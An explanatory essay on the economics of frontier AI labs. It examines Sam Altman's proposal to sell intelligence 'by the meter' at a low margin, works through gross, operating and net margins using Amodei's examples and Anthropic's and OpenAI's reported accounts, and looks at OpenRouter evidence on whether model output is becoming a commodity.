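# Should frontier AI labs become low-margin infrastructure providers? Margins, market structure and competition

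## The proposal to sell intelligence by the meter at a low margin

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best available capability. They spend very large sums on computing power before they know how much customers will pay. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could accept a low margin permanently, keeping only a small part of each dollar of revenue after costs, if it sold enough. He took Stripe, which handles payments for other businesses, as his model. Whether a lab should want this depends on what it sells, what its costs are, and how much competition limits its margin.

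### What a lab sells and what it pays for

A model costs money in two phases, training and inference. During training, a very large number of specialised chips process data for weeks or months to produce the model's parameters, which are stored as a file of numbers. During inference, chips use those parameters to answer a request. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compares training to the 22 years a person spends on an education, and inference to the second in which an educated adult solves a physics problem.

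Training is a fixed cost. The lab pays it before the model earns anything, and the amount does not depend on how many customers use the model. Inference is mostly a marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, so the total grows with use. A price that covers only inference therefore does not cover training. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be a very profitable company if it did not pay for training (Willison, 2025). Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which also pays for training, research and much else, had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

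The usual unit of sale is the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Tokens differ in cost because larger models need more computation for each one. A model that reasons at length before it answers also produces more tokens. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's top user consumed about 100,000 tokens a month some six years ago, and the top user now consumes roughly 100 billion.

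Labs charge for tokens in two main ways. Other companies' software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), which is already metered because the lab bills for the tokens that go in and come out. A subscription gives a person access to an application such as ChatGPT for a flat monthly fee, so the lab carries the risk of heavy use. Labs usually limit usage to reduce that risk, and they can change the limit without changing the price. Novaknown points out that ChatGPT's Pro plan still costs $200 a month but buys half the usage it once did. Assistants that run all day in the background make the problem worse. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, connected OpenAI's new subscription tiers of September 2026 with the cost of running them.

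Labs also compete with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Any company with the hardware can run such a model and sell access to it without having paid for the training. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Novaknown, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At the Stripe conference, Altman said that most customers want the best and fastest model available, but that he expected the share of demand going to open models to rise.

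The AI industry can be divided into four layers, each building on the one before. The first is chips, from firms such as Nvidia and AMD. The second is data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out; The AI Corner (2026) lists Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Google and Amazon among OpenAI's suppliers. The third is models, and the fourth is applications, which use models to do work for customers such as programmers, law firms and call centres. Few companies keep to one layer. OpenAI sells applications, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and also designs chips. In August 2026 it presented early results from Jalapeño, the first chip it has designed, which does only inference (OpenAI, 2026). Altman had said in March that the project aimed to produce the inference chip that was cheapest and did the most work per watt, though perhaps not the fastest.

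### What Altman proposed

Altman made the proposal on 29 April 2026, in a conversation with Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder and chief executive, at Stripe's conference. OpenAI and Stripe have close ties. Altman was one of Stripe's first investors, OpenAI is a large Stripe customer, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was Stripe's chief technology officer before he co-founded OpenAI (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

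In Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, Collison asked about a widespread fear that the labs will move into applications and displace the software businesses that now build on their models, and then perhaps other industries. Altman replied that some labs do want this but OpenAI does not. He said OpenAI should be "an infrastructure provider", and that he would be happy with a "forever-low-margin" business as long as it could be huge and grow fast. Customers would buy intelligence from an "intelligence meter", a name he was not sure about, and use it to automate work inside their companies or to build products. Individuals could also buy it and take it with them.

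After stating this preference, Altman added something closer to a forecast. He said large margins will be hard to earn in AI anyway because switching costs (the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing supplier) are low. As evidence, he cited how easily programmers had just moved from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's. Smarter models should make switching even easier, because a customer can have an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, do the work.

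Altman presented the proposal as an aspiration ("I don't know exactly how to do this yet"). He did not say how low the margin would be, or whether he meant the margin after inference costs alone or after training costs as well. The distinction matters because a lab can be comfortably profitable by the first measure while losing billions by the second.

Some of the praise for Stripe may have been courtesy to a host, but Altman had been making the same case elsewhere. Seven weeks earlier, on 11 March, he told an infrastructure summit held in Washington by the asset manager BlackRock that every model provider's business would come to look like "selling tokens". Intelligence would be "a utility like electricity or water" that people buy "on a meter", according to Rev's transcript. In the same talk he said he wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", an old energy industry slogan that he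 conceded had not quite worked. Taken literally, the two aims conflict, but they are compatible if the price of a unit keeps falling while people use far more units. Altman said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, roughly 16 months later. He had used the slogan before. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he used it at the Federal Reserve in July 2025, where he claimed that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years.

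Altman put the proposal more bluntly on 21 April in Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes him as saying, "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin". He added that any positive margin would do, because demand has no limit.

This was a change of emphasis for the company. As late as October 2025, in a conversation that the venture capital firm a16z published, Altman described the data centres as support for a personal AI that "gets to know you". He has since called the intervening period his own mistake. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report on a later podcast, recounts Altman saying that OpenAI had spread itself over too many consumer and media products because it feared revenue would not keep up with its purchases of computing power, and that it had since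 gone back to selling AI for others to build on.

### The case in five premises

Altman did not set the argument out in steps. It rests on five claims, which can fail separately.

1. Switching is easy, so margins will be thin in any case. If this is right, a low margin is hardly a strategy, because every lab will end up with one and the only question is how to survive on it. If it is wrong, a lab that charges little gives up money it could have had, and owes its investors a reason. A remark later in the same talk sits awkwardly with the premise. Altman recalled investors who had expected Stripe to become a commodity, a product that buyers treat as the same whoever supplies it. They were mistaken, he said, because customers tend to stay with a supplier that has a great product and behaves reasonably. Should AI customers prove equally loyal, large margins may be less hard to earn than he told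 Collison.

2. Demand at low prices is so large that volume replaces margin. Altman's claim is that demand rises more than in proportion as the price falls, and that at a low enough price it is "effectively uncapped". In economic terms, the price elasticity of demand is above one: a price cut of one per cent raises the quantity sold by more than one per cent, and revenue goes up. Profit is a stiffer test, since each extra token also costs something to produce. Altman's answer, as 龙 reports it, is that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training. The scale matters a great deal here. Five per cent of $2 trillion is $100 billion, while five per cent of OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 is $285 million. The hardware has to exist, too. Altman complained at the BlackRock summit that OpenAI was always short of capacity, and Axios observed that such shortages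 put a ceiling on a lab's revenue. There is also the matter of rivals. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* objects to the idea of letting inference revenue outgrow the training bill on the ground that every other lab has the same plan.

3. Metered infrastructure ties the supplier's success to its customers', as at Stripe. Stripe collects more when its customers take in more money, and Altman wants OpenAI to stand in the same relation to the whole economy. A token meter makes a looser tie, because it runs whether the customer's project earns anything or not. By June 2026 Altman was calling the cost of tokens "a huge issue", as Morales (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs*, reported. In October he went further and told John Collison, Stripe's other founder, that he disliked the token as a unit of billing. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛*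 (2026) summarises what followed from that dislike: OpenAI planned to drop token billing with its next generation of models and charge a single price per task, and customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even when it came out dearer, because they did not trust a price whose basis they could not see. So the proposal has a meter, but OpenAI and its customers do not yet agree on what the meter should count.

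4. A lab can stay in that layer and not take over its customers' businesses. Here the difficulty is to say where the layer ends. Altman told Collison that the data centre, the model and the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) are best thought of as one cluster that puts out usable intelligence. Companies whose product merely patches a weakness in that cluster should expect the next release to make them redundant. He also wants Codex to cover "all the work you do in front of a computer", and planned to send engineers to help chief executives automate their own jobs. An infrastructure provider might do all of this in good faith. A software company that sells to the same office workers could be forgiven for seeing a competitor.

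5. The result is good for the wider economy. Altman's argument at the BlackRock summit started from scarcity. If there is too little computing power, either the price rises and AI goes to the rich, or society rations it by central planning, which he thinks nearly always goes badly. The remedy is to "flood the market". At Stripe he added a political reason, that wide access guards against the concentration of power in a few hands. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* was less charmed, and read the word "utility" as a quiet request for public subsidy, given that OpenAI's finance chief had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for its data centres. The company's executives withdrew that suggestion. This premise is also the most independent of the five: cheap AI could do the public a great deal of good and ruin the firms that supply it.

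### Other courses open to a lab

Altman's proposal competes with several other ideas of what a lab should become.

- A lab can sell access to its models at a lasting and healthier margin, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects margins in the industry to settle at a moderate level.
- It can move up the stack and sell finished applications, agents and services, where the customer pays for work done and has less reason to compare token prices.
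- It can be a consumer technology company with an API business attached, the course that Altman discussed in 2025 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.
- It can charge by result, as OpenAI has begun to do with some large customers who, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, pay only when the AI completes a task such as handling a support request.
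- It can rent out its data centres as raw computing power, a possibility that the investor Ben Horowitz raised with Altman in the October 2025 conversation.

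## What "low margin" means in a lab's accounts

The margin Altman is willing to keep low could be any of three accounting figures, each of which subtracts more costs from revenue than the one before.

- Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue. Cost of revenue is what a company spends on delivering the things it has sold. For a lab that is mainly inference for paying customers.
- Operating margin = (revenue − cost of revenue − other running costs) ÷ revenue. For a lab the other running costs include training, the rest of its research, most salaries and marketing.
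- Net margin = net profit ÷ revenue. Net profit is what remains after interest, tax and items outside the business itself, such as a change in the value of what the company owes its investors.

Gross margin is the closest of the three to a measure of price. A lab with a gross margin of 50% charges twice what it spends on serving customers, and a lab with a gross margin of 75% charges four times what it spends. But the cost of revenue excludes training, so a lab can have a high gross margin and no profit. If it takes in $100 and spends $30 on serving customers and $80 on training and everything else, its gross margin is 70% and its operating margin is minus 10%.

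### Amodei's two examples

Dario Amodei worked through the arithmetic in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei stressed that the numbers were stylised and not Anthropic's own. They cover only compute, the industry's word for computing power and its cost.

In one example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and has forecast its demand correctly. Half of the compute goes to inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half goes to training. After paying for both, the lab keeps $50 billion.

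Amodei meant the other example to explain why the leading labs were still losing money. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion in inference, so over its life it makes a profit of $2 billion. That same year, the lab spends $10 billion training the successor, so the company as a whole loses $7 billion.

| | Lab with steady demand | One model over its life | Company in the year it sells that model |
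|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| Inference | $50bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Gross margin | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Training | $50bn | $1bn | $10bn |
| Profit or loss | $50bn | $2bn | −$7bn |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 33% | 50% | −175% |

The loss comes entirely from growth in training costs. The model leaves $3 billion after inference, so the company would break even if the successor cost $3 billion and keep $2 billion if it cost $1 billion again. On these numbers, a lab can at most triple its training budget each year without losing money. Actual growth is in this range. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, although those totals include inference. Amodei expects the increase to level off because compute cannot keep tripling in an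 economy that grows far more slowly.

### The gross margin at which a lab breaks even

The examples contain a general rule. Suppose that compute is a lab's only cost. Let C be its yearly compute bill, t the share of that bill that goes on training, R its revenue and g its gross margin. The lab spends (1 − t)C on inference. By the definition of gross margin, its inference bill is also (1 − g)R. Therefore:

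(1 − g)R = (1 − t)C

The lab breaks even when revenue equals the compute bill, that is, when R = C. The two then cancel, which leaves:

g = t

So the lab breaks even when its gross margin equals the share of compute that it spends on training. If it spends half its compute on training, it needs a gross margin of 50% to break even, which means its tokens must sell, on average, for twice what they cost to produce. A company that hosts an open-weight model and trains nothing breaks even at half that price, if its inference costs the same.

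The same equation gives the operating margin at any other gross margin:

operating margin = (g − t) ÷ (1 − t)

In Amodei's steady lab, training is half of the compute bill and the gross margin is 67%, so the profit margin is (67% − 50%) ÷ 50%, or about 33%. In the growing company, training is $10 billion of an $11 billion compute bill, or 91%. Its gross margin of 75% is well below that, so it makes a loss.

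Real labs also pay staff, advertise and rent offices. If those costs take a share s of revenue, the break-even gross margin rises to t + s(1 − t). A lab that spends half its compute budget on training and 20% of its revenue on other costs breaks even at a gross margin of 60%.

Altman has said that any positive margin would do. If he meant gross margin, the plan does not work, because a gross margin of 5% pays for training only if training takes no more than 5% of the compute bill and the lab has no staff. If he meant operating margin, the plan is coherent. A lab that trains with half its compute and wants to keep 5% of revenue after training needs a gross margin of 52.5%, even before paying staff. So unless training shrinks to a small part of the lab's spending, "forever-low-margin" can only mean a thin operating margin on top of a substantial gross margin.

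A lab could try to reduce its training costs relative to sales by ending training and selling only the models it has. Amodei says it would soon fall behind and have no demand, and Patel thought such a lab might enjoy about two months of profit. Anthropic's sales support both views. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Training may be a fixed cost, but a lab has to pay it again with every new model. Sales could also outgrow the training bill, as Altman hopes, which depends on volume.

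Patel also objected that the training share is not fixed, and that if AI progress is valuable, a lab should put more than half of its compute into research and make no profit. Amodei replied that returns to research are roughly logarithmic, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and past a certain point a lab does better to serve customers or hire good engineers. He claimed that the share would settle somewhere in the middle, though not necessarily at 50%, and below the gross margin that labs can earn. By the formula above, a lab makes a profit exactly when its training share is below its gross margin.

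Neither of them pointed out what the objection implies for customers, which is that a lab can have a thin operating margin either because it charges little or because it spends a great deal on research. Suppose two labs each keep 5% of revenue after paying for compute. The first uses half of its compute for training and charges 2.1 times the cost of inference. The second uses 80% for training and charges 5.3 times the cost of inference. Both could truthfully call themselves low-margin businesses, but customers of the second would pay 2.5 times as much for inference that costs the same to run.

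### Profit also depends on a forecast

A lab does not fully choose its operating margin, because it has to order compute a year or more before it knows what demand will be. In Amodei's account, how the lab then divides that compute between research and inference depends on demand. If demand is weak, the lab uses the idle capacity for research, so it trains better models but loses money. Strong demand for inference leaves less compute for research and raises profit. The table below keeps the steady lab's $100 billion of compute and 67% gross margin and changes only the demand.

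| Revenue | Inference | Left for training | Profit or loss | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90bn | $30bn | $70bn | −$10bn | −11% |
| $100bn | $33bn | $67bn | $0 | 0% |
| $150bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn | 33% |
| $180bn | $60bn | $40bn | $80bn | 44% |

Customers pay the same price in every row. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares this position to an airline's, which pays for its leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats.

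This makes a deliberately thin operating margin risky. Amodei described margin as the buffer between buying too much compute and buying too little. A lab that plans for revenue of $100 billion and costs of $95 billion makes no profit if sales come in 5% below plan, and a forecast for a market that multiplies every year can easily miss by more than that. Stripe can operate on a small cut of each payment partly because it does not have to commit to the cost of next year's payments in advance.

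### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company files before it sells shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures a week later. Auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 quarterly figures.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue (what it spent on serving customers) of $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue rose by 135% from a year earlier, which implies it was about $1 billion in the first half of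 2025. Revenue in that period was only $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was about 12%.

Press reports disagree about research compute. Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion in the half-year. This cannot be right, because the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and serving together, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion is probably the total research and development expense, including researchers' pay. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers. If the whole cost of revenue was compute, and all other compute was for research, research took about $6.5 billion, or 73%. That would leave some $3.2 billion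 of the $9.7 billion for salaries and other research costs, which is plausible.

Under the break-even rule, a training share of 73% requires a gross margin of 73%. Anthropic's gross margin was 85%, so it would have kept 45% of its revenue if compute had been its only cost. Instead, it made an operating loss of $693 million, or 4% of revenue. The difference is about $8 billion of other costs, equal to 49% of revenue, including marketing, administration and pay, much of which was in shares. Amodei's examples leave out these costs, but at Anthropic they were nearly as large as the cost of compute, so a lab that wants to keep 5% of its revenue has to account for them.

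The figures change quickly from quarter to quarter. The table uses data from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals gives the first quarter's compute and adjusted margin.

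| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | $974m | −$567m |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter loss. One was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the operating margin would have been about 8%. The other was that it bought $5.0 billion of compute, half of the quarter's compute bill, on short-term contracts at prices well above those of its long-term contracts.

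The short-term purchases complicate Amodei's account of profit. In his example, a lab that has ordered too little compute cuts back on research and earns more. Anthropic had ordered too little and bought the rest at short notice, so part of the gain from strong demand went to its suppliers. It has since committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and expects the long-term capacity to be cheaper.

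Price cuts also reduced the margin. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the adjusted operating margin would have been about 18%, so a cut of a little over 3% in the average price lowered the margin by nearly three points. Cheaper tokens may have drawn in some of the extra usage, in which case the effect was smaller.

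Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and the charitable charges. Leaving out donations makes it easier to compare one quarter with another. Leaving out share-based pay is harder to defend in a company whose main expense after compute is people, since employees would otherwise want cash and shareholders bear the cost of the new shares. Reports of the adjusted margin also differed for a few days. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's figure of 11% for the third quarter, which the amended filing replaced with 15%.

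Net margin is almost useless here. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. But $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts, which are investors' loans and payments that will turn into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money left the company. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the same period, and about $3.45 billion remained after capital spending, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The same filing contains figures that could support calling Anthropic hugely unprofitable, slightly unprofitable or profitable.

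### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises the statement as showing revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which is an operating margin of minus 160%. The net loss was $60.4 billion. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

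Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 because the cost of cloud servers grew faster than revenue. OpenAI had forecast 46%. Anthropic expected 40% for 2025, up from minus 94% in 2024, so the two labs' gross margins looked similar a year ago.

If the 33% applies to the audited figures, OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on serving customers in 2025 and about $25 billion on everything else. That $25 billion is nearly twice its revenue, so the company would have lost about $12 billion even if inference had cost nothing. To break even with the same usage and costs, it would have had to charge about 2.6 times as much, for a gross margin of about 74%. Customers would probably have bought less at those prices.

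To earn a 5% operating margin on its 2025 costs, OpenAI would have needed about $36 billion in revenue. Its 2025 accounts and the loss that Novaknown reports for the first quarter of 2026 both give an operating margin of about minus 163%. The "low margin" that Altman presents as a sacrifice would therefore be a great improvement on both results. Anthropic, which has not promised to keep its margins low, is already much closer to a low positive operating margin, with a gross margin of 85%.

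### How accounting choices change the margin

Some of the difference between the two labs comes from how they count revenue. Both sell models through cloud companies, which bill the customer and keep part of the price. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the full price of certain sales as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps from some partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal.

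If the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure) of a $100 sale and inference costs $30, the lab ends up with $50 in every case.

| How the lab counts the sale | Revenue | Gross margin | Margin after both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full, with the cut as a selling expense | $100 | 70% | 50% |
| In full, with the cut in the cost of revenue | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| Only what the lab keeps | $80 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

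Counting cloud sales in full makes revenue larger and any positive operating margin smaller. The effect on gross margin depends on where the lab records the cloud's cut. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly criticize the company for not disclosing how much it pays each one. If the clouds kept a fifth of those sales and Anthropic booked the payments as a selling expense, moving them into the cost of revenue would lower its gross margin from 85% to about 77%, which would still be very high.

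Free users raise a similar problem. Their inference costs as much as anyone else's, and a lab can count it in the cost of revenue, as part of running the service, or as marketing, since some free users later subscribe. Suppose a lab has $100 of revenue and spends $30 on inference for paying users and $25 on inference for free users. Its gross margin is 45% if it counts the $25 in the cost of revenue and 70% if it counts it as marketing. Its operating margin is the same either way. The choice matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay for what they use.

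Outside estimates of gross margin can go wrong in a related way. Before the filing, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left that quarter after paying for all its compute, including research, so the estimate is much closer to that figure than to a margin that counts only the cost of serving customers. Sacra warns against the same confusion, noting that revenue per dollar of compute, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, is not a gross margin because the compute includes research.

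The treatment of training costs makes the largest difference. American accounting rules generally require a company to book research spending when it happens, so a growing lab deducts the cost of training its next, larger model from the sales of its current, smaller one. In Amodei's second example, the lab makes a profit of $2 billion if it matches each model's training cost to that model's revenue, but a loss of $7 billion if it counts training costs in the year they occur. Defenders of the labs' finances tend to prefer the first method. It fairly describes whether past models were good investments, but it makes the company look healthier than it is, since the lab cannot earn next year's revenue without paying for next year's model.

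The gap between the methods depends on how fast the training budget grows. If it grows fourfold a year, the budget six months ago was half of today's, so a lab that charged each model's training against sales six months later would report half of what it currently spends on training. Once the budget stops growing, the two methods produce the same margin. A lab that planned to operate permanently at a low margin would want to know that steady-budget margin, and a margin per model overstates it as long as each model costs more than the last.

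A lab's operating margin can also depend on how it obtains its hardware. When Anthropic buys computing as a service, it records the expense as the capacity becomes available. It increasingly leases the equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that accountants treat such leases more like investments, as when an oil company drills a well. The cost is then spread over several years. Two labs with the same chips, prices and customers could therefore report different operating margins because one rents its computing by the hour and the other leases the machines.

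## Whether model output is a commodity

With a gross margin of 85%, Anthropic charges nearly seven times what it spends on serving its customers. A wheat farmer cannot do that, because buyers can get the same wheat from a neighbour at the going price. Altman expects AI margins to become thin because customers can leave so easily, and some recent prices seem to support his view. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that tokens were starting to sell more like salt or wheat.

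Model output is a commodity if buyers see competing models as the same product, can switch between them easily, and choose on price. A market can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Diners can go to a different restaurant every night, but they do not think all restaurants are alike, and many pay well above the lowest price in town. Altman infers thin margins from easy switching without addressing whether buyers think the models are alike.

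### What companies buy and what they pay

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study so far of how companies buy models. Its main source is OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one API and pay each supplier's posted price plus a fee of about 5%. The study uses prices and daily token counts from OpenRouter's public pages, along with records of individual firms' usage from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. It measures quality with an Artificial Analysis index that combines eight benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge, reasoning and coding; Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models.

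Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and it handled just under 1% of the inference market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Azure's customers are probably more established, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there at the time.

The number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and the number of companies hosting them has more than tripled since late 2024, to 90. Nearly all the new entrants offered open-weight models. Prices for a given capability collapsed, and a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, which uses only OpenRouter data and compares the market with those for earlier technologies.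 *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, reprints some of the comparisons. Deregulation cut the price of a long-distance phone call by about 90% in 15 years, and computing became roughly a hundred times cheaper each decade under Moore's law. The article attributes the faster fall in AI prices to smaller models that can now do the same work, better hardware and serving software, and competition among suppliers.

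However, customers did not pay less per token in 2025. The average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers moved to better models as these became affordable, and the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the index.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026. The average price paid per token fell by 17% a year over that period, as customers moved to models that offered capability more cheaply. The price of a given level of capability fell much faster, by 71% a year. But the prices of the same model versions, tracked from week to week and weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year. Nearly all of the fall came from new releases. A wheat farmer with too few buyers lowers the price, but labs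 have mostly left an old model's price alone and lost business to newer models.

Labs have cut prices more often since the summer of 2026. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. Roytburg reports that the average price paid per million tokens by American businesses on Ramp, a spending management platform, fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. Part of that drop came from price cuts and part from customers switching to simpler models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses Ramp's October data, reports that the average fell by another 21% over the previous month.

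### Whether buyers see the models as alike

If buyers cared only about measured capability, two models with the same score would sell at about the same price. Demirer and colleagues tested this with a regression on 152 models. Closed models cost about twelve times as much as open-weight models with the same score and similar features. The ratio falls to nine after controlling for the model's age, and to about seven after also controlling for who made it. Demirer and colleagues summarize the gap by saying that open-weight models are about 90% cheaper, which is a ratio of ten.

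Most buyers still chose the closed models. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open-weight models consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens, but their weekly data show the share rising to 45% in August 2025 and falling back to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue put the average share at 20% of tokens and less than 5% of revenue.

These shares are old by the standards of this market. Tunguz's *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle* reports that by mid-2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.2 was handling more tokens on OpenRouter than the leading closed models. Ordinary businesses have been slower to adopt open-weight models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that 6.4% of businesses that buy AI use them. This is probably an overestimate, because Ramp counts every customer of a marketplace such as OpenRouter as a user of open-weight models, though these marketplaces also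 sell closed ones.

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed small. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months, and Epoch AI more recently estimated the lag at about four months. But Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, much of the demand for the closed one has moved to better models.

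The closed models are not interchangeable either. Programmers on OpenRouter favoured Anthropic's models for much of 2025, then many started using xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve types of use. In late summer 2026, businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. Some of the difference was due to which models they chose from each lab. Ramp's economist told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that the advantage was shrinking as OpenAI won customers with lower prices.

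### How readily customers switch

A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a short piece of text, and models there rarely stay in the lead for long. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a frontier version loses 96% of its revenue share in its first year, and that newer models from rival labs take about four fifths of the lost share.

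The market was growing so fast that a frontier version could lose most of its share and keep most of its revenue, so a fall in share doesn't necessarily mean that customers left. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had near the start.

Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days on either side of several major launches and saw little immediate movement between labs. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much usage as the new model gained, but OpenAI's and Google's leading models were hardly affected. Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week, helped by a coding application that offered it free, while usage of the other leading models stayed about the same. Applications seem to adopt new models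 for new work more readily than they move existing work to them. Even so, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* calls it surprising that older models keep so many users on a site where switching is easy. It suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, that users may have built their applications around one model, or that the models may really differ.

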